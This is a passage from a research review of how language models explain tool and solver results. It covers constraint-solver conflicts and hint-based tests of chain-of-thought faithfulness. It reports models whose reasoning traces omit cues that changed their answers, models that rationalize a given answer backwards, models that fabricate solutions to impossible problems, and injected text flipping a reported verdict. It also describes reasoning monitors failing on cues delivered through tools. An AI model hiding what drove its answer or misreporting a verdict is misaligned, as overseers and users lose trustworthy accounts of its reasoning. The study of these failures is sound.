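Neither Dai and colleagues nor Li and colleagues, who cite ToolPoker, ran a swapped-action test. To reduce ToolPoker's errors, Dai and colleagues suggest adding a reward for reasoning that agrees with the solver's output, but they didn't try it. This reward would help when the model ignores the solver, but it wouldn't discourage rationalization, because an argument for the swapped action also agrees with the output the model received.

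ToolPoker would probably justify a swapped action, because the reasoning in its training examples always supported the action in the prompt, and its reward depends on giving the solver's action. But it sometimes gives a different action from the solver's, so this isn't certain.

In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) ran a related experiment in mathematics, secretly replacing one tool result per problem with a plausible wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5 still answered 21 of 29 problems correctly, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 22 of 27. When a prompt made the models check their work before finishing, they got all 55 graded problems right. In 11 of those, the model had repeated the call and received the true result.

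These problems were easy enough for the models to solve without the tool. In one, Sonnet received 88/5 as the value of 2x² − 2 at x = 3, worked out that it should be 16, and reported the error. A poker model can't recompute an equilibrium this way, so it has much less basis for detecting a wrong result. The study scored only final answers, and didn't measure how often the models that accepted a false result wrote an argument for it.

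The best evidence on explanations comes from Shkolnikov, who tested two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one experiment, one of ten numbered options was selected by random sampling and put into the conversation as the model's own choice. When asked later, the models favoured that option in about 99% of cases, and their explanations matched it, even though it had been chosen at random. When the conversation contained a choice and a reason for it, the models gave that reason.

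This resembles the case of the Jack, where a random draw picks the action and the model then has to explain it. It also suggests a simple improvement to ToolPoker's interface, which could return "bet, drawn at random with probability one third; checking has the same value" instead of just "bet" and a set of probabilities. The model would then have the true reason before it started writing.

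## Reporting a solver's verdict to the user

Even if ToolPoker's interface returned the true reason for a bet, the model would still write the explanation the player reads, and could give a different reason. The model can also misreport a verdict that has been checked. The conference organiser's constraints, that A comes before B and C is not first, become unsatisfiable if we add "A not first", so talk A has to go first. But if the organiser asks whether it does, the model could still answer, "No, A can go later," even when the solver's verdict comes with a certificate.

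### A condition for each step

Huang and Deng state separate conditions for the steps from a question q to an answer a:

- **Formalization:** D(φ) = D(φ*), where D(φ) is the correct verdict for the formula the model wrote, and φ* is a formula that captures what the user meant.
- **Verdict:** v = D(φ), where v is the verdict that the system passes on.
- **Report:** ê(a) = ρ(v), where ê(a) is the conclusion in the answer, and ρ is the rule that turns a verdict into a yes or no.

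The rule ρ depends on the question. "Unsatisfiable" means yes to "Does A have to go first?" and no to "Can A go later?", although both questions lead to the same formula.

If all three conditions hold, the user reads the right conclusion. A valid certificate guarantees only the condition on the verdict. Huang and Deng assume that the translation is faithful and study the report.

### Computing the conclusion from the verdict

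An answer often restates the verdict and then draws a conclusion, and either can be wrong. Huang and Deng compare three automatic checks, which would treat answers about talk A as follows:

| The model's answer | Does the conclusion fit the real verdict? | Is the restated verdict the real one? | Does the conclusion fit the restated verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsatisfiable, so A must go first" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
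| "Unsatisfiable, so A can go later" | No | Yes | No |
| "Satisfiable, so A can go later" | No | No | Yes |
| "Satisfiable, so A must go first" | Yes | No | No |

Only comparing the conclusion with the real verdict catches both wrong conclusions. Huang and Deng prove that any check that catches every wrong conclusion and accepts every right one has to compare the conclusion with ρ(v). But a system that can compare them has already computed ρ(v), so it can print ρ(v) instead of the model's conclusion.

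The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but the result is useful in practice. For a yes-or-no question, the system can print the computed conclusion instead of letting the model state one and then checking it. Printing is also easier, because a checker first has to find the conclusion in the model's prose. Huang and Deng avoided that problem by making the models end with two lines in a fixed format. In 2023, Pan and colleagues had already used fixed rules to compute the conclusion for true-or-false questions.

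But printing ρ(v) doesn't guarantee that the rest of the answer agrees with it. "A must go first" could appear above an argument that A need not go first. In the table's last row, two errors cancel out, so the report meets Huang and Deng's condition even though it misstates what the solver returned.

Under ordinary conditions, models rarely get the conclusion wrong. Huang and Deng gave five open models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, a verified verdict and asked them to explain it and state a conclusion. Four of the models always gave the right conclusion. Llama-3.1-8B reversed it in 4 cases out of 240. The paper doesn't specify what the 240 covers, and its design gives only 24 cases per model in each condition. If the 240 cases were split equally among the five models, Llama had 48 and its error rate was about 8%, not 2%.

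This was an easy test, because the prompt included the rule for interpreting the verdict and the models had not already reached their own answers. In *When to Trust Tools?*, where models also worked on the problem themselves, they often kept a wrong answer after the tool returned the right one. Huang and Deng also found that untrusted text in a model's context can lead it to report the opposite of a certified verdict.

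### Examples and refutations

An organiser who learns that no schedule exists will want to know why. No rule can compute the reason from the word "unsatisfiable" alone, so the explanation needs other output from the solver.

A satisfying assignment is the simplest kind of explanation. If the organiser asks whether B has to be second, the valid schedule ACB, which puts B third, fully explains why the answer is no. But an assignment shows only that a solution exists. If the solver returns ABC, that schedule doesn't explain why the solver returned it instead of ACB.

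When there is no solution, the solver can supply a refutation. Suppose the organiser adds two constraints to the original schedule: A can't go first, and B can't go second. Now every order breaks at least one constraint:

| Order | Constraints it breaks |
|---|---|
| ABC | A not first, B not second |
| ACB | A not first |
| BAC | A before B |
| BCA | A before B |
| CAB | C not first |
| CBA | A before B, C not first, B not second |

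This list proves by enumeration that no schedule fits. Huang and Deng used the same method to confirm "unsatisfiable" verdicts on formulas with 8 or 10 variables, which have 256 or 1,024 possible assignments. But readers of the list still have to work out for themselves why no schedule fits. A short argument is more helpful: neither A nor C can go first, so B must, but A has to come before B.

A solver's own proof is seldom a good explanation for the user, though a program can check it easily. Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues explain in *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* (2025) that a solver first rewrites the user's constraints into a form it can handle, often adding variables that mean nothing to the user. For example, it might split "x + 4 ≤ y or y + 6 ≤ x" into two parts and add a variable a₁ that switches one of them on. Each step of the proof can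 then derive a long statement of the form "this or that or that", sometimes about a₁.

Their method breaks the proof into smaller steps that each narrow the possible values of individual variables. It removes steps about added variables, replaces the rewritten constraints with the user's original ones, and looks for a minimal set of reasons for each step. In the toy schedule, one step would derive slot(B) = 1 because neither A nor C can go first, and the next would show that this conflicts with "A before B".

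The fastest version of this method was about 100 times faster than the previous one on Sudokus and factory schedules with no solution. A slower version produced explanations that averaged 2.2 steps for the factory schedules and 62.6 for the Sudokus. Bleukx and colleagues measured the number and size of the steps but didn't test whether people understood them.

The slower version can also replace the solver's reasons with simpler ones, so the result isn't a record of how the solver reached its verdict. That matters less in scheduling than in poker, where an argument that an action is best may be false. If the organiser's constraints conflict, any valid argument that they do gives a true reason why no schedule exists.

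### Minimal sets of conflicting constraints

The argument that B would have to go first uses three of the four constraints, all except "B not second". A minimal unsatisfiable subset, or minimal core, is a set of constraints that can't all hold together but has a solution if we remove any one of them.

Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, finds such a set with a deletion test. The program removes one constraint and runs the solver on the rest. If there is still no solution, the constraint stays out; otherwise it goes back in. For the schedule, the test runs like this:

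| Constraint removed | Result for the rest | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A before B | BAC and BCA fit | Keep it |
| C not first | CAB fits | Keep it |
| A not first | ACB fits | Keep it |
| B not second | No schedule fits | Discard it |

Suppose the model reports, "There is no valid schedule because B can't go second." This explanation is wrong, although it sounds reasonable because B's constraint is one of the two new ones. An organiser who persuades speaker B to accept the second slot will still have no valid schedule, as the last row of the table shows. Anyone with the program can rerun that check.

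The organiser can also use the conflict to see what to change. *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) defines a minimal correction subset as a set of constraints whose removal makes the problem solvable, with no unnecessary removals. Here there are three such subsets, each containing one constraint: "A before B", "C not first" and "A not first".

Knowing one minimal conflict isn't always enough to fix the problem, because there may be others. Suppose we add the constraint "B not first". "A before B" already implies it, but adding it creates a second conflict with "A not first" and "C not first", because one of the three talks must go first. An organiser who knows only about the original conflict might drop "A before B" and find that there is still no schedule. Dropping "C not first" or "A not first" would resolve both conflicts.

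#### Mistranslated or impossible

A conflict can also help the model. When a solver returns only "unsatisfiable", the model can't tell whether the problem is impossible or its own translation is wrong. Sarkar tested two open models on 77 puzzles and planning problems, 14 of which had no solution. When the weaker model received only the solver's raw message, it kept editing its program until it found a "solution" to 11 of the 14 impossible problems. When it received the minimal conflict, it did this for only one. The stronger model invented no solutions in either condition.

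Sarkar attributes the difference to the listed conflict. But the prompt that listed it, unlike the one with the raw message, also told the model that the problem might really be impossible and that, if so, it should leave its program unchanged. This advice may have accounted for much of the improvement.

### Putting the conflict into words

Conflicting constraints can also explain why a system recommended one plan instead of another. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) does this for degree plans and project schedules. If a student asks why Programming Fundamentals isn't in semester 4, the system adds a constraint that places it there, requires the new plan to be at least as good as the original, and uses the solver to find a minimal set of conflicting constraints.

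If a plan exists, the student's alternative is as good as the recommendation. If no plan exists and the conflicting requirements include the one about quality, the alternative is allowed but would make the plan worse. If the conflict doesn't involve quality, the degree rules make the alternative impossible.

The student can't wait until semester 4 to take Programming Fundamentals. The degree requires Operating Systems Programming, which runs only in autumn and requires one of two other courses. Both of those run only in spring and require Programming Fundamentals. Semester 4 is a spring semester, so a student who takes Programming Fundamentals then can't take either course until semester 6. The degree ends that semester, which leaves no autumn for Operating Systems Programming.

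Lera-Leri and colleagues asked a language model why a course recommended for semester 2 wasn't in semester 3, without giving it the solver's analysis. The model replied that semester 3 would violate the prerequisites of other courses. In fact, semester 3 would have been just as good, and the solver would have found no conflict. The model gave a false reason because the question implied that there was an obstacle.

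Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *TRACE-cs*, measured how much a solver helps with such questions. They gave GPT-4.1 a course schedule and all its constraints, then asked it 550 questions. Its explanations were correct for 54.1% of them. When a solver found a minimal set of constraints and GPT-4.1 only had to put them into words, all 550 explanations were correct. They were also about half as long as GPT-4.1's unaided explanations, which tended to list most of the constraints that applied. Vasileiou and Yeoh judged the explanations themselves and tested only one model, which newer models have overtaken.

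A model can still leave out part of a conflict it has been given. Lera-Leri and colleagues gave GPT-4o the constraints in each conflict as a list of English sentences. Its explanations mentioned an average of 64% of the constraints for degree plans and 69% for project schedules. When the prompt also described which constraints were related, the averages rose to 84% and 85%. The model usually mentioned every constraint when there were fewer than five.

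For the question about semester 4, the explanation based on the plain list mentioned three of the eight constraints. It added vaguely that university rules "may restrict when certain subjects can be taken", but left out the compulsory autumn course.

These omissions are serious because every constraint in a minimal conflict is necessary. "A can't go first and has to come before B" doesn't explain why there is no schedule, since CAB satisfies both constraints. Rerunning the solver with only the constraints in the explanation would reveal the omission. The experiments date from March 2025, and newer models probably omit less. Lera-Leri and colleagues counted only how many of the real constraints each explanation mentioned, so their measure would miss any invented ones.

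The safest option is to print the conflict without using a language model. Experts have already written an English sentence for each type of constraint in both systems. A fixed template could produce, "No schedule fits, because these requirements conflict: A before B, C not first, A not first." The language model could add a smoother version underneath, and readers could compare the two.

A template that prints the constraints' English descriptions works less well when the model writes the constraints itself, because the model probably writes the descriptions too. If it encodes "A before B" as "A immediately before B" but keeps the organiser's wording as the description, the template will print a constraint the solver didn't use. When the model writes the constraints, the descriptions should come from the formulas.

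### Solver execution traces

A solver can also record what it does as it runs. Deransart and Oliveira (2009), in *Towards a Generic Framework to Generate Explanatory Traces of Constraint Solving*, distinguish the full sequence of states that an observer might want to know about from the trace the program records, which is usually compressed. They call a trace faithful if the full sequence can be reconstructed from it. A reader may still be unable to find the reason for the verdict in a faithful trace.

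For the impossible schedule, a simple solver that tries A, then B, then C would leave this trace:

1. A in slot 1: rejected by "A not first".
2. A in slot 2, B in slot 1: rejected by "A before B".
3. A in slot 2, B in slot 3, C in slot 1: rejected by "C not first".
4. A in slot 3, B in slot 1: rejected by "A before B".
5. A in slot 3, B in slot 2: rejected by "B not second".

(The trace omits attempts to put two talks in the same slot.) Step 5 also breaks "A before B", but this solver happened to check "B not second" first and stopped there. A model could write, "The solver rejected the last option because B can't go second." That would be true of the run, but it would lead the organiser to the one constraint that makes no difference. The minimal conflict is more useful than the trace for explaining why no schedule exists.

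The trace is more useful for the original problem, where there is no conflict to report and the solver returned ABC because of its search order.

Bruno (2026), in *Moxia*, describes a mathematics system that builds its explanations from such records. The language model, if one is used, only rewrites the question in a fixed format. A program written for that type of problem computes the answer and records its steps. Fixed rules then turn the record into prose, which Bruno calls "a view of the derivation rather than a description of it".

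In one question, the task is to count the ways seven people can sit around a table if no two of three particular people are neighbours. The model writes only n=7 and k=3. The program counts 3! = 6 ways to seat the other four people and 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to place the three people in different gaps among the four between them, so the answer is 6 × 24 = 144. If a program only applies a formula, the explanation is one line stating that, with no invented steps.

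With this design, a language model can't add a false reason after the answer is known. But the program may only have multiplied 6 by 24, and then the argument about gaps came from whoever wrote the program. Fixed rules can also produce false statements. Many of Moxia's answers come with a theorem for Lean to check, and when Bruno first compiled all the theorems, seven failed. Two of those were false statements attached to correct answers. The approach also takes a lot of preparation. Moxia has 5,741 separate routines, and it gives no answer when none of them fits a question.

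## Influence from a tool that the written reasoning does not mention

An explanation can agree with everything the solver returned and still leave out what determined the answer. Suppose the conference organiser's assistant can search old emails as well as call a solver. The solver finds that ABC and ACB both satisfy the original constraints. An email shows that the organiser would like speaker C to finish early, so the model picks ACB and explains that this schedule meets every constraint. The explanation is true and matches the solver's log, but it omits the email that led the model to choose ACB over ABC.

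### The hint test

To look for such omissions, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with an added cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning trace mentions the cue. The acknowledgement rate is the fraction of switched answers whose traces mention it. This test changes only the input, unlike the edits to checklists and reasoning described earlier.

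Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe it, one version reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

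Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They found traces that contained an error and then continued as if it had never happened. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a trace in which a model calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and later uses the correct value, 13, without comment. Such a trace clearly leaves something out, but it doesn't show where the 13 came from. When researchers plant a hint, they know which cause to look for.

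Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint moved the wrong answer to position A, and it changed only 186 answers. The other five added text to the question. Young used two automatic methods to decide whether a trace acknowledged the hint, and the percentages differ a lot:

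| Added text | Answers that switched | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by phrases and a panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Metadata lists this answer as the key | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
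| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7 | 82.6 |

The five hints produced 498 × 12 × 5 = 29,880 runs, so about a third of the answers switched. Claude found an acknowledgement in 7,161 of the 10,276 traces behind those answers, which gives

7,161 / 10,276 = 69.7%

The other method counted 8,485 traces, or 82.6%, as acknowledging the hint. It accepted any trace containing certain phrases, such as "professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three models. Claude, by contrast, had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A trace that mentions the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds could therefore pass the phrase check and fail Claude's.

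The ranking of the models isn't very stable across the two methods, though Young considers it so. Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh by Claude's judgment and first by the other method. DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% by Claude's judgment, almost twice the rate Chen's group found. Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints. An acknowledgement rate therefore depends on the hint and the judge as well as the model.

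Models also acknowledged the hint much less often in their final answers than in their traces. By a rough keyword count, they mentioned it in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as systematic suppression, though final answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user whose provider hides the trace will usually not learn about the hint.

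### Cues in a tool's output

In all these tests the cue was part of the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) compared cues in the user's message with the same text in a tool's output. The cues came from sources such as emails and browsing history, and revealed which of two sides the user preferred, for example liberal or conservative. Some cues summarised the preference, while others were raw material from which the model had to infer it.

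The study covered 15 open models, ranging from 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, and 5,000 prompts with cues. For the tool version, the researchers wrote a tool call and its result into the conversation. The model continued from there, so it read the result but had not decided to call the tool.

In one scenario, a user in Greene County, Ohio, asks what arguments to make at a town hall about resettling 200 Afghan refugees. The tool returns old messages in which the user wants to tutor refugees and is angry that the United States abandoned its Afghan allies. In its trace, GPT-OSS-120B mentions neither the messages nor the user's preference, and plans a "balanced" set of talking points. Its answer is a one-sided guide to arguing for the grant, with a speech outline urging the board to vote yes. When the researchers plant conservative messages instead, the model again plans in its trace to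 be neutral, but in its answer it argues about costs to the county and asks for safeguards.

One Claude Haiku 4.5 judge read only the trace and another read only the answer. A trace counted as an acknowledgement only if it included a stated intention to tailor the answer to the preference; merely mentioning the preference wasn't enough. If 50 of 100 answers take the user's side and 30 of those 50 have traces that include this intention, the acknowledgement rate is 30/50, or 60%, and the rate of unacknowledged adoption is 20/100, or 20%.

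Across all models, 58% of answers took the user's side when the user's message contained a summary, and 43% did when a tool returned raw material. All 15 models were less likely to acknowledge tailoring their answers when the cue came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The share of answers that took the user's side without acknowledging it was 3 to 21 points higher with the tool.

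The source of the cue also made a difference. These are the acknowledgement rates for Qwen 3.5-9B when the cue came from a tool, in percent:

| Source | Tool returned a summary | Tool returned raw material |
|---|---|---|
| User profile | 87 | 68 |
| Browser history | 52 | 37 |
| Personal notes | 45 | 42 |
| Email | 26 | 10 |
| Slack messages | 11 | 15 |

When the same text was in the user's message, the model's rates ranged from 83% to 97% across all sources. A tool result looks more like a retrieved record than a user's own words do, so the researchers also tested the summary inside profile tags in the user's message. Unacknowledged adoption was still clearly higher for 14 of the 15 models when the summary came from the tool.

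Instructing the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in unacknowledged adoption for seven models and widened it for four. For the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because they became worse at acknowledging cues in the user's message. Warning the models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. More reasoning effort raised GPT-OSS-120B's acknowledgement rate for summaries in the user's message from 15% to 82%, while its answers took the user's side about as often as before. The extra effort made little difference to some other models.

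Gema and colleagues also had GPT-5.6-Luna read whole conversations and score how likely it was that the model had tailored its answer. Given one tailored and one untailored answer, GPT-5.6-Luna would score the tailored one higher 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Showing it the model's reasoning trace improved detection slightly for cues in the user's message, but made no clear difference for cues from a tool.

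They conclude that monitoring a model's reasoning may be less reliable when preferences arrive through tools or have to be inferred. They don't claim to know why. Training may have taught models to treat tool output as less important, or models may report the two kinds of information differently.

#### Did the cue change the answer?

The results on acknowledgement are clear, but they are weaker evidence that cues from tools secretly changed the answers. The cues were split evenly between the two sides, so a model that ignored them and always favoured the same side would still match the user's preference half the time, and it would be right not to mention the cue. The actual rates were close to 50%, ranging from 43% to 58%.

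Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting a case only if the model took no firm position without the cue. But refusals also passed this check, as with the question about refugees, and we can't tell from a refusal which side the model would have taken. The models seem to have had their own preferences. When users stated a preference in the message, all 15 models sided with egalitarian users more often than with elitist ones, by 35 to 69 points.

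The two answers about refugees are better evidence, because the model changed sides when the cue did. Since the dataset contains both cues for every scenario, researchers could count only the answers that change sides with the cue. It would be much harder to argue that the traces for those answers are faithful if they don't mention the cue.

Like these cues, a solver's verdict reaches the model as tool output. But models may acknowledge verdicts more often, because the user has usually asked for the calculation and there is little reason to leave it out. Emails that lead the model to choose one valid schedule over another are much closer to what Gema and colleagues tested.

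### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every omitted hint as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. A trace compresses a large internal computation into a few paragraphs, so it has to leave things out. It can omit one influence and still describe the others correctly. For example, "ACB satisfies every constraint" omits the email but contains nothing false.

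Researchers repeated the hint test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to those traces, including one that replaced the whole trace with three dots. This changed the model's answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so those traces had affected the answer even though they didn't mention the hint.

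They also sampled each answer 128 times, reasoning that a model that had merely left out the hint should mention it in another attempt. The probability that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned the Stanford professor hint was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the other two models. More attempts made little difference when the hint was in metadata or in the formatting of the examples.

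The figure of 90% sounds better than it is. If every attempt had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the probability of at least one mention in 16 attempts would be

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

Users normally get one attempt, which in this example would leave out the professor 87% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that their measure could be picking out occasional honest runs, but argue that this is less likely because the results differ between hints.

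Their strongest evidence separates two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let x be the question and c the trace the model writes for it, and let xₕ and cₕ be the versions with the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in the model's answer when the hint is added but the old trace is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the original question is kept but the trace is replaced with one written under the hint's influence. If the hinted answer starts at 10% and rises to 30% with only the hint and to 50% with only the new trace, the direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is 40. For the professor hint, every model showed an indirect effect on every dataset, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. The hint changed the answer partly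 through those traces, so they were not purely post-hoc.

Barez and colleagues reply that a faithful explanation must disclose the critical causes of an answer, but doesn't have to describe every internal step. A hint that changed the answer is surely a critical cause. They accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but still consider any notable amount of unfaithfulness dangerous. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and estimated that 21.7% relied on reasoning traces to show what a model was doing, for example to diagnose its errors.

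One of their examples also shows why an indirect effect can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. A prompt contained a trigonometry problem and the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that used 0.8 as the value of a cosine and ended in 4. An analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because that would lead to 4. If we gave the model this derivation with the original question, it would probably answer 4 again, so the derivation would have a large indirect effect. Yet the derivation is misleading as well as incomplete, because it presents 0.8 as the result of a calculation that the model didn't do.

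Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission alone doesn't prove a trace false. But their tests show only that a trace affected the answer, which doesn't make its contents true. An incomplete explanation can still mislead someone who needs the missing part. If the organiser has since changed their mind about speaker C, they will want to know that an old email decided the schedule.

### A solver connected through hidden states

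In the systems discussed so far, a tool's output enters the model's context as text, so anyone reading the log can at least confirm that the model received it. *The Bicameral Model* (Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu, 2026) describes a design in which the model that answers the user never receives the tool's output as text.

The system consists of two language models that generate text in parallel, each producing one token at a time. The primary model reads the question and writes the answer. The auxiliary model has instructions for using a calculator, Z3 or Python, but never receives the question. A small network connects their hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer before it chooses a token. Training adjusts this network and, in some versions, a few small added components, but not the two language models.

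At each step, the network translates the primary model's hidden state into a form the auxiliary model can use and mixes it into the auxiliary's own:

hₐ ← (1 − σ) hₐ + σ f(hₚ)

Here hₚ and hₐ are the hidden states of the primary and auxiliary models, f is the translation, and σ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the receiving model's state. The translated signal leaves the auxiliary's state unchanged when σ is near 0 and replaces it when σ is near 1. A second connection of the same kind runs from the auxiliary to the primary.

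If the user asks for 4 × 3, the auxiliary model writes "calc(4\*3)" and the software inserts "=12" into the auxiliary's text. The result changes the auxiliary's hidden states, which change the primary model's, and the primary writes "4 \* 3 equals 12". This raised accuracy on arithmetic from 36.2% to 96.5% with two models of half a billion parameters each.

#### Logic puzzles with Z3

Flamant and colleagues tested the design on ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 puzzles in which clues determine who lives in which house, who owns which pet and so on. Both models were copies of Qwen3-0.6B. The auxiliary wrote the clues in a small formal language, which software translated into input for the Z3 solver.

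| System | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B alone, with reasoning | 37.5 |
| The same model with written instructions for using Z3 | 24.6 |
| Connecting network trained without an auxiliary model | 7.5 |
| Two connected models with Z3 | 64.7 |

The model with written instructions never made a successful query to Z3. The version without an auxiliary had as many trainable parameters as the full system, so the extra parameters alone can't explain the improvement. The full system's score had a standard deviation of 6.7 points across training runs and fell from 82.8% on the smallest puzzles to 36.7% on the largest. It also depended heavily on familiar wording. A version trained for half as long solved 48.3% when its training included clues in ZebraLogic's style, but only 10.3% without them.

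Most failures were formalization errors. In one run with 248 wrong answers, 65% occurred because the auxiliary used names or values it had not declared, 24% because the text ended before the auxiliary had entered all the constraints, and 9% because the constraints contradicted each other.

#### What each text reveals

In the one puzzle that Flamant and colleagues print in full, three people live in three houses. The primary model restates the clues in English, and the auxiliary translates them as it goes. For example, the primary writes that the spaghetti lover is directly left of the cat owner, and the auxiliary writes

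`@food:spaghetti.house+1=@pet:cat.house;`

Z3 then returns the solution to the auxiliary, and the primary writes the same solution. The primary can reproduce Z3's output from the signal it receives, even though the software never inserts that output into the primary's text.

Before giving the solution, the primary even generates text that mentions its source: "My neural interface to an SMT solver for Zebra puzzles informs me" (Z3 is an SMT solver). The statement is true, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness because the training examples contained a similar phrase. Flamant and colleagues trained the version without an auxiliary on the same kind of data, so it presumably learned to generate this sentence too, although it had no solver.

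Someone who reads only the primary's text can check the solution against the clues, but can't see which constraints Z3 received or whether it ran. If the auxiliary had mistranslated "directly left" as "somewhere to the left" in the clue about the spaghetti lover and the cat owner, the reader would still see only the original English clue. The text also doesn't explain how the solution follows from the clues.

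The auxiliary's text is much more useful for checking the solver. It contains every constraint and Z3's reply, so anyone can run the program again. The reader also needs the original question to check whether the constraints match the puzzle. Like a log of ordinary tool calls, the text can't show whether the primary used the result.

The two texts together still omit what passed between the models. In a setup with two larger models and a Python tool, one problem was to find the number of factors of 2⁴ · 3⁵ · 4⁶ · 6⁷. The auxiliary had never received the problem, but its program began by setting the exponent of 2 to 23 and the exponent of 3 to 12. Both are correct, since 4⁶ is 2¹² and 6⁷ is 2⁷ · 3⁷, but the program contains no step that combines the original exponents. Python used the two values to calculate 24 × 13 = 312.

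The system can record σ at every token, which shows when each model could receive the other's signal. In the arithmetic examples, the connection back to the primary was nearly inactive until the calculator returned a result. This is consistent with the result passing through at that moment, but σ measures only the strength of the connection, not what passes through it.

An intervention test could show whether a particular answer came from Z3. The researcher would replace Z3's solution in the auxiliary's text with a different one and check whether the primary's answer changed to match. If it did, the primary must have received the solution through the hidden states, because the question and its own text would be unchanged. Flamant and colleagues report no such test. Their comparison with the version without the auxiliary shows that the auxiliary improves overall accuracy, but a user with one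 solved puzzle can't tell whether Z3 or the primary model solved it.
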